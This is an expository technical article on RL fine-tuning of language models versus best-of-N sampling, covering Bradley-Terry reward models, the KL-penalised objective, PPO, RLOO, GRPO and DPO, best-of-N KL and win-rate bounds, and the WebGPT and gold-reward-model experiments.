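# Three limitations of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning for language models: weaker results than best-of-N sampling, no access to closed models, and training toward an average rater

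## How reward-based fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling work

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (RL fine-tuning) adapts a language model after its main training. A developer has the model answer many prompts, gives each answer a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward usually comes from human judgements, in which case the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics say that sampling several answers and keeping the best (best-of-N sampling) is much simpler and gets better results with the same reward. They also object that outsiders cannot use RL fine-tuning on a model whose owner keeps the weights private, and that it fits a model to one standard set of preferences, regardless of who the user is.

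### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement-learning researchers call $\pi$ the policy.

The usual template for RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts (supervised fine-tuning). This produced the base model for everything that follows. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each of another 33,000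 prompts. The team used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings (36 for a ranking of nine answers) to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Third, the team applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score answers in place of the contractors. In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

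Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons to collect comparisons rather than more demonstrations. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

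$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each answer its reward, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train the reward model by searching for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

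Suppose a reward model scores four answers that explain to a child why the sky is blue: A is wrong (−0.4), B is right but full of jargon (0.2), C is right and plain (1.1), and D is right and plain, with a good example (1.9). The gap between D and C is 0.8, so the formula predicts that raters choose D over C 69% of the time. The gap between D and A is 2.3, so it predicts that they choose D over A 91% of the time.

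The formula's predictions depend only on differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 10 to all four scores would not change the predictions. The reward $r$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging. The fit therefore treats two raters who want different things from the same prompt as one rater whose choices vary.

### The training objective and its exact solution

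With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers to prompts from a collection $D$. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer distribution has moved from the base model's. For a given prompt, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new model's answers. An answer that has become five times as probable contributes $\log 5$, about 1.6. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes movement away from the base model.

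The penalty is needed because the reward model measures answer quality imperfectly. It learned from answers that resemble the base model's, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Without the penalty or a similar restraint, training can raise the score while real quality falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

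This objective has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each possible answer as a free variable, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum:

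$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model is therefore the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward. The factor $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the base model could give only the four answers about the sky, each with probability 25%, the optimum would look like this:

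| Answer | Reward | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| B | 0.2 | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| C | 1.1 | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| D | 1.9 | 25% | 58% | 80% |

A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the model on the answer with the highest reward. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward, because the formula only reweights the base model's probabilities.

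Training is still useful even though the solution is known, because using that solution directly requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of just 20 tokens, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the factor as "formidable to compute". *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that $Z(x)$ is an average over the base model's own answers, so it can be estimated by sampling some of them and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, though, a few rare and very high-scoring answers dominate that average, and a modest sample tends to miss them.

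Even an exact value of $Z(x)$ would not be enough to generate an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and under the ideal policy the probability of each token depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible continuations after it. Computing that average for every candidate token is infeasible. RL fine-tuning avoids this computation by adjusting the weights step by step until the model's ordinary token probabilities approximate the ideal ones.

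### Four training algorithms

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty is subtracted at each token. PPO also trains a value function, a second network that estimates the final reward from a partly written answer. If things turn out better after a token than the value function predicted, the update makes that token more probable, and if they turn out worse, it makes the token less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits the incentive for large changes. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20%, say) in the rewarded direction within one update, moving it further does not improve the objective. The value function is typically as large as the language model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which makes it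 a considerable burden.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. It treats the whole answer as a single action and has no value function. In the example, ignoring the KL penalty, answer D scores 1.9 against a mean of 0.3 for the other three, so its advantage is 1.6 and the update makes it more probable. Answer A's advantage is about −1.5. Because each mean excludes the answer's own reward, subtracting the mean reduces noise without introducing bias. *Back to Basics* (2024), which brought RLOO to language models, reports that even plain REINFORCE, the decades-old algorithm RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate (the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred to another's).

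*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also compares answers within a group. GRPO subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives D an advantage of about 1.4. It keeps PPO's limit on large updates and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by removing the value function, though it still needs the current model and the reference model.

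Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the reward model as a separate network, and with reinforcement learning too. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the optimal policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the recorded comparisons,

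$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. It is not an RL algorithm in the strict sense, but it aims at the same optimum from the same comparisons, and it too has to change the weights.

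### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N leaves the model as it is. For each prompt, the base model produces $N$ independent answers, the reward model scores all of them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes it as an argmax, which in the notation used above is

$$y_{\mathrm{best}} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

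Suppose that four draws for the question about the sky produce the answers A, B, C and D. Best-of-4 returns D, with a reward of 1.9. A user who samples the base model once gets one of the four at random, with an average reward of 0.7. We can also use the four scores to estimate the average reward for smaller values of $N$. Across the six possible pairs, the better answer scores 1.35 on average, and across the four possible sets of three, the best answer scores 1.7 on average. So the second sample adds 0.65, the third 0.35 and the fourth 0.2, though each takes as much computation to generate as the first.

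The main practical drawback of best-of-N sampling is the computation it requires for every question. With $N = 128$, the provider generates and scores 128 answers per question for as long as the service runs. RL fine-tuning concentrates its extra computation in training, and afterwards the model generates only one answer per question.

Best-of-N sampling also shifts the distribution of answers that users see, even though it changes no weights. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compute the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for four samples and 3.9 for 128. Because the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, it reached only about 10 in their largest run, which used 60,000 samples per prompt.

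### The three complaints

In the workshop paper *Value Augmented Sampling* (2024), Han, Shenfeld and colleagues divided existing ways of adapting a model into two groups: search methods such as best-of-N, which are effective but take too much computation to run in practice, and RL methods such as PPO, which take little computation to run but are "not competitive in performance". The longer version, *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024), criticizes RL fine-tuning for producing weaker results than best-of-N, being unusable on closed models, and training toward an average rater.

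The group's own method steers a frozen model's choice of tokens with estimates of future reward, and the merits they claim for it show what they want from an adaptation method. Such a method should raise the reward about as much as best-of-N does with a large $N$, use less compute than search at inference, and train stably. It should also work without access to the weights and let whoever deploys the model combine several rewards and decide how much each one counts. By their account, RL fine-tuning meets only the requirement for low compute at inference.

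*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* attributes RL's weaker results to the difficulty of training the policy and the value function together, since each changes while the other is learning from it. This cannot fully explain weaker results from RLOO and GRPO, which have no value function. The paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues as evidence that RL lags behind best-of-N, but that study's results are mixed. It found that PPO moves much further from the base model than best-of-N for the same gain, but also that PPO eventually reached a higher peak, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for human raters.

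RL fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it requires access to them. Customers of a closed model don't have that access, because the owner offers the model only through an API (a programming interface that takes prompts and returns text). They can still use best-of-N sampling, which needs nothing from the model except samples.

Han and colleagues describe the last limitation as a lack of personalisation. They say the training produces a "standardized, static" model, although users want different things. They do not claim that it trains the model toward an average rater. That stronger claim concerns what a reward model learns when the people who supply the comparisons disagree, and it needs separate evidence. Best-of-N sampling doesn't avoid the problem if it uses the same reward model, because it will pick the same kind of response for everyone.

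The three complaints differ in kind and need different tests. Whether RL does worse than best-of-N is a question about optimisation, and a fair test compares the answers each method produces with the same base model and reward model. Access to closed models depends on what their owners permit through their products and terms of service, which can change from year to year. The complaint about preferences concerns the objective itself. Even perfect optimisation would not resolve it, because the exact closed-form solution above still uses a single $r$ for all users. The test for this complaint is whether people's disagreements are systematic enough that a reward fitted to one person predicts that person's choices better than the shared reward does.

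## What it means for best-of-N to beat reinforcement learning

Papers that rank best-of-N above RL fine-tuning compare the two in different ways. Four comparisons are common, and a method can do better on one and worse on another.

| Comparison | Held equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at equal KL | Divergence from the base model | Average score from the reward model |
| Win rate at equal KL | Divergence from the base model | Share of comparisons won against the base model |
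| Quality at equal inference compute | Computation per question | Reward, win rate or human preference |
| Best quality at any cost | Nothing | The highest quality each method reaches at its best setting |

Researchers compare methods at equal KL because a small divergence suggests that the base model's other abilities have survived, but KL is an imperfect guide to side effects. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect, and some of its DPO models nearly doubled the average length.

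Reward and win rate are easy to confuse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes a curve that relates reward to KL and fits it to win rates, with GPT-4 judging the model's answers against the dataset's. The fit was good, but unlike a reward, a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A win rate against dataset answers also differs from a win rate against the base model.

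### How far best-of-N moves and how often it wins

For best-of-N, both the KL divergence and the win rate can be calculated from ranks alone. For a given prompt, each possible answer has a quantile $u$, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. An answer with $u = 0.9$ scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's answers. If no two answers tie and no single answer has an appreciable probability, the quantile of a random base-model answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever scale the reward model uses.

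The best of $N$ answers has a quantile below $t$ only if all $N$ of them do, which has probability $t^N$. Differentiating gives a density of $N t^{N-1}$, where the base model has a density of 1. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its rank:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N u^{N-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For $N = 4$ the factor is 4 at the very top, 0.5 at the median and 0 at the bottom. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns gives the KL formula from the previous section:

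$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u \, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/N$. The win rate is simpler still, because an answer at quantile $u$ beats a share $u$ of the base model's answers:

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an intuition for best-of-N's win rate against the base model. If we draw $N+1$ answers from the base model, best-of-N chooses from $N$ of them and the remaining one is its opponent. Each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins one time in $N+1$.

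| N | KL from the base model | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest win rate possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

These win rates assume that the same reward model both picks the answer and judges the comparison. Human judges sometimes disagree with the reward model, so the win rate would likely be lower than 99.2% if they judged instead.

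### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treat $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and showed that it can be very loose. In their example, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one is better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all $N$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^N$. The better answer's probability can at most double, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 3.86 at $N = 128$.

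The four answers about why the sky is blue, each with a base probability of 25%, show a milder version of this effect. Four independent draws often contain repeats, and best-of-4 returns the top answer, D, 68% of the time, C 25%, B 6% and A 0.4%. The exact KL of that distribution is 0.59, compared with 0.64 from the formula. The win rate is also lower, at 77.9% instead of 80.0%, if a tie counts as half a win.

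The formula overestimates the KL divergence because a likely answer occupies a whole interval of quantiles. Best-of-N favours the upper part of that interval over the lower, but both parts are the same text, so this does not change the output. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, makes this precise with the data-processing inequality, the standard theorem that merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. According to Mroueh, the formula is exact when each answer has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

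How much this matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For $N = 128$, this guarantees an error below 0.01 when $\delta$ is under about three in ten million. A request for an essay easily meets that condition, but a question like "What is the capital of France?" does not. When they tested prompts of the second kind on Google's Gemma 9B, the formula gave a result well above the true value.

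The formula overestimates the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model, so plots of reward or win rate against KL that rely on it understate how well best-of-N does. If a paper reports that best-of-N beats a trained model at equal KL, correcting the formula would widen that lead.

### The highest win rate at a given KL

Since an answer's chance of beating the base model is its quantile, a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers. Maximising the win rate with a limit on KL is therefore the problem that the previous section solved, with $u$ in place of the reward. Gui and colleagues used this to find the best possible policy:

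$$\pi_c(y \mid x) = \frac{c}{e^c - 1}\, e^{c u}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The constant $c$ stands where $1/\beta$ stood before, and a larger $c$ means a larger divergence. Integrating over $u$ gives the win rate $W$ and the KL:

$$W = \frac{e^c}{e^c - 1} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = cW - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

To compare this policy with best-of-4, look for the $c$ that produces a KL of 0.636. Trying values leads to $c \approx 4.92$, for which $e^c \approx 137$:

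$$W \approx \frac{137}{136} - \frac{1}{4.92} \approx 1.007 - 0.203 = 0.804$$

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 4.92 \times 0.804 - \log\frac{136}{4.92} \approx 3.956 - 3.319 = 0.637$$

The best possible policy wins 80.4% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. They differ slightly more in how they reweight answers. The best possible policy multiplies the probability of the very best answers by about 5 and that of median answers by 0.42, while best-of-4 multiplies them by 4 and 0.5, respectively.

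Gui and colleagues found that the gap is largest at $N = 2$, where it is less than one percentage point, and that it shrinks quickly toward zero as $N$ grows. When $c$ is large, $W$ is close to $1 - 1/c$ and the KL is close to $\log c - 1$. Setting that KL equal to the KL of best-of-N gives $c \approx N + 1$. The optimal win rate is then about $1 - 1/(N+1)$, which is the win rate of best-of-N. They conclude that best-of-N is "essentially optimal" on this measure. So if the reward model is the judge and ties are rare, a trained model can do almost no better than best-of-N at the same KL.

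Gui and colleagues argue for maximising win rate because comparisons show only which answer is better. Any transformation of the reward that keeps the order of the answers fits such data equally well. Best-of-N gives the same output under all of these transformations, whereas the RL objective changes its target. The Bradley-Terry model gives a meaning to the size of a reward gap, but only by assuming a particular link between gaps and choice probabilities. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure where rewards have a real scale, because it counts a narrow win and a large one the same.

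### Average reward at equal KL

On average reward, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is unbeatable, and the proof takes two lines. Write $\pi^*$ for that solution and $\bar r(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$. Taking the logarithm of the closed form and averaging over the answers of any other policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{\beta} + \log Z$$

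The same equation holds for $\pi^*$ itself, with zero on the left. If both policies are equally far from the base model, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$\bar r(\pi^*) - \bar r(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The KL divergence between two different policies is always positive, so every other policy at the same distance as $\pi^*$ has a lower average reward. In the sky example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.59 at a KL of 0.59. The exact optimum at the same KL, with $\beta \approx 0.65$, has an average reward of 1.60.

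If best-of-N gets a higher average reward than an RL-trained model with the same base model, reward model and KL, the problem is that training missed the optimum of its objective, not the objective itself. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the exact optimum is by definition at least as good as any other method, yet best-of-N often beats sophisticated RL methods in practice.

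They also proved that, under certain conditions, best-of-N becomes equivalent to the optimum as answers get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence between the two, divided by the number of tokens $m$, goes to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws the $m$ tokens independently and that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens. The KL limit is $\delta$ per token, and $N = e^{m\delta}$. As $m$ grows, almost all of best-of-N's answers have the same token frequencies as the optimum's, and so the same reward per token. By the identity above, two policies with the same KL and nearly the same reward must be nearly the same policy.

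The theorem's conditions are far from real use because it assumes independent tokens, while tokens in a real answer depend heavily on one another, and because $N$ has to grow exponentially with length. A limit of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens already requires about 22,000 samples. The theorem also controls only the divergence per token, so the total could still grow. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes the independence assumption and proves the same limiting result for sequences in which each step depends on a fixed window of earlier tokens and the reward adds up over neighbouring steps, but $N$ still grows exponentially.

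For finite $N$, Mroueh bounded the divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy. The bound contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but also one that grows exponentially as the penalty coefficient falls, so it guarantees little under strong optimisation. It also requires bounded rewards, and Mroueh notes that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) places the same condition on the equivalence. Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results from a numerical check. For randomly generated models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

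Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that best-of-N matches the optimum exactly only for one family of reward distributions, in which rewards have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. In the notation used here, the reward must equal a constant plus $\beta(N-1)\log u$, because dividing that by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives a quantity proportional to $u^{N-1}$, the weight that best-of-N applies. For any other rewards, best-of-N loses some average reward relative to the optimum.

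### When reward and win rate disagree

To see how much best-of-N gives up and what it gains in exchange, suppose the rewards of the base model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Weighting the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts the reward distribution up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its width, at a KL of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. The average reward therefore rises by $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh proved that no method can gain more at the same KL, provided that the tails of the base model's reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

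At the KL of best-of-4, the exact optimum gains $1.13\sigma$ and best-of-4 gains $1.03\sigma$, but best-of-4 has the higher win rate against the base model, 80.0% to 78.7%. At the KL of best-of-128, the win rate is 99.2% for best-of-128 and 97.5% for the optimum. The optimum's extra reward comes from a few exceptionally high scores, each of which counts the same as any other win when computing the win rate.

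Average reward and win rate disagree more when some prompts have more variable rewards than others. RL fine-tuning uses one $\beta$ for all prompts, so the optimal model moves furthest from the base model where rewards vary most. Suppose the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ on half the prompts and $\sigma = 1.5$ on the other half. At an average KL of 0.636, the optimal model gains 1.26 in average reward and wins 74.9% of comparisons with the base model. Best-of-4 has the same KL on every prompt, gains 1.03 and wins 80.0%. A perfectly trained model can therefore lose to best-of-N by five points on win rate at equal KL. A best-of-N lead in win rate is evidence of poor training only if it is larger than the gaps that can arise with perfect training.

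Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide some evidence that the theoretical square-root pattern also holds for language models. They proved the same ceiling for true quality, rather than the reward model's score, assuming that answer quality is normally distributed. They then trained small reward models on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for people. One formula, which also accounts for the amount of comparison data, closely fitted the results for both best-of-N and reweighting the base model's answers. Reweighting is the ideal that RL fine-tuning aims for but may not reach, so the formula may not fit models trained with PPO.

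### Equal computation and best quality at any cost

KL divergence doesn't measure the compute needed to produce an answer, which is why Gui and colleagues call the usual comparison between best-of-N and trained models "not fully fair". Two sampling methods that involve no training show most clearly how much this compute changes a ranking. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with a method they call rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. If a share $w$ of the base model's answers pass, the method needs $1/w$ draws on average, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and wins $1 - w/2$ of comparisons.

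| Method | Average draws | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same draws | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same KL | 1.9 | 0.64 | 73.5% |

Rewind-and-repeat beats best-of-N by a wide margin when both use the same number of samples, but loses by almost as much when both have the same KL divergence from the base model. Both results are valid. A provider that pays for computation and has no other reason to preserve the base model's behavior would choose rewind-and-repeat, while one that wants to change that behavior as little as possible would choose best-of-N.

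A trained model has a large advantage when computation per question is equal, because it can use sampling as well. If training reproduced the best-of-32 distribution exactly, as methods such as BoNBoN attempt, one answer from the trained model would beat one from the base model 97.0% of the time. The best of four answers from the trained model would have the same distribution as best-of-128 from the base model and win 99.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best of four from the base model. But training also takes compute. If it takes as much as generating 15 million answers, and the alternative is best-of-16, the trained model saves 15 answers per question and makes up for the training compute after a million questions, leaving aside the compute for scoring.

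Computation also limits how far best-of-N can move from the base model. Its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so matching a trained model at a KL of 30 would take about 29 trillion samples per question. Comparisons at equal KL are therefore possible only fairly close to the base model, and they don't measure what RL fine-tuning achieves at higher KL.

When the comparison is about the best quality each method can reach, regardless of KL or computation, each method runs at its best setting and that outer region counts too. If the reward model were perfect, theory would predict a tie. Best-of-N as $N$ grows without limit, and the exact RL optimum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, both give the highest-scoring answer that the base model can produce. Differences in peak quality must therefore come from errors in the reward model, training that falls short of its optimum,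 or limits on computation.

The choice of axis also explains part of the mixed findings of Gao and colleagues. When they plotted quality against KL divergence, PPO gained quality more slowly than best-of-N, and also lost it more slowly once over-optimisation set in. When they plotted it against the reward model's score, a given score corresponded to similar true quality for both methods. PPO's larger divergence is a disadvantage only if you want the model to stay close to where it started.

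## Experiments that compare the two on human preferences

Human raters preferred best-of-N in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) but PPO in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Experiments that replaced the raters with a reward model or GPT-4 also had mixed results. All of this work dates from 2021 to 2024. The base models were versions of GPT-3 and 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are far weaker than current models, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

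### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model runs searches, opens pages and quotes passages, then writes a paragraph-length answer that cites the quotes. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of the whole process and about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, which produced the base model, and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons.

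PPO and best-of-N both started from that base model and used the same kind of reward model. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred best-of-64 to the base model 68% of the time and the PPO-trained model to the base model 58% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these judgements, we can estimate how the two would have done against each other. A win rate of 68% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.75, and 58% to a gap of 0.32. The difference of 0.43 implies best-of-64 would beat PPO in about 61% of comparisons.

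Judged by the reward model, best-of-64 would have beaten the base model 98.5% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so differences between people probably explain some of the gap between the human result and 98.5%, and errors in the reward model explain the rest.

The two methods differed in both KL and computation. Nakano and colleagues stopped PPO training at a KL of about 12 from the base model, summed over a whole session of browsing and answering. The formula for best-of-64 gives at most 3.2, so PPO moved nearly four times as far from the base model and gained less. But best-of-64 needed 64 sessions per question, while the PPO model needed one, and they found RL somewhat useful when computation per question was limited.

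They also sampled several answers from the PPO model and kept the best. This did little better than best-of-N on the base model, even though the trained model should in principle have an advantage, so they left RL out of their main evaluation.

RL's measured gain also depended on how well the team had tuned the base model. The team closed much of the initial gap by choosing the base model's number of training passes and sampling temperature more carefully. A study that compares RL with a carelessly tuned base model will overstate what RL adds.

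### The gold reward model experiment

Collecting enough human ratings to trace how quality changes over a long range of KL would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and defined an answer's true quality as its gold score. They had a GPT-3 model write pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these artificial comparisons. Finally, they optimised the proxy's score with PPO and best-of-N, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

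One riddle from the experiment shows that the proxy score can rise while the gold score falls. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about the swirling air in a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At $N = 30{,}000$, the gold score was back up to 0.55 for an answer about potholes. Results for a single question are noisy, but averages over many questions follow much smoother curves.

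Gao and colleagues expressed those curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They set the base model's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fit well:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{BoN}} - \beta_{\mathrm{BoN}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, $\alpha$ controls the gains, and $\beta$ controls the losses from over-optimisation (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and RL peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a score of $\beta d$.

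Some invented coefficients make the shapes easier to see. Let $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-N, $\alpha = 0.6$ for RL, and $\beta = 0.2$ for both:

| KL | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 55 | −3.5 | 1.48 (peak) |

Best-of-N outperforms RL at low KL divergence from the base model but falls behind at higher KL. The last two best-of-N entries are theoretical, since even a KL of 16 would require about 24 million samples per question.

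The fitted curves show the same general pattern, in which RL improves more slowly but reaches a higher peak. Gao and colleagues say that RL uses "far more KL" than best-of-N, but they don't give a single ratio. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

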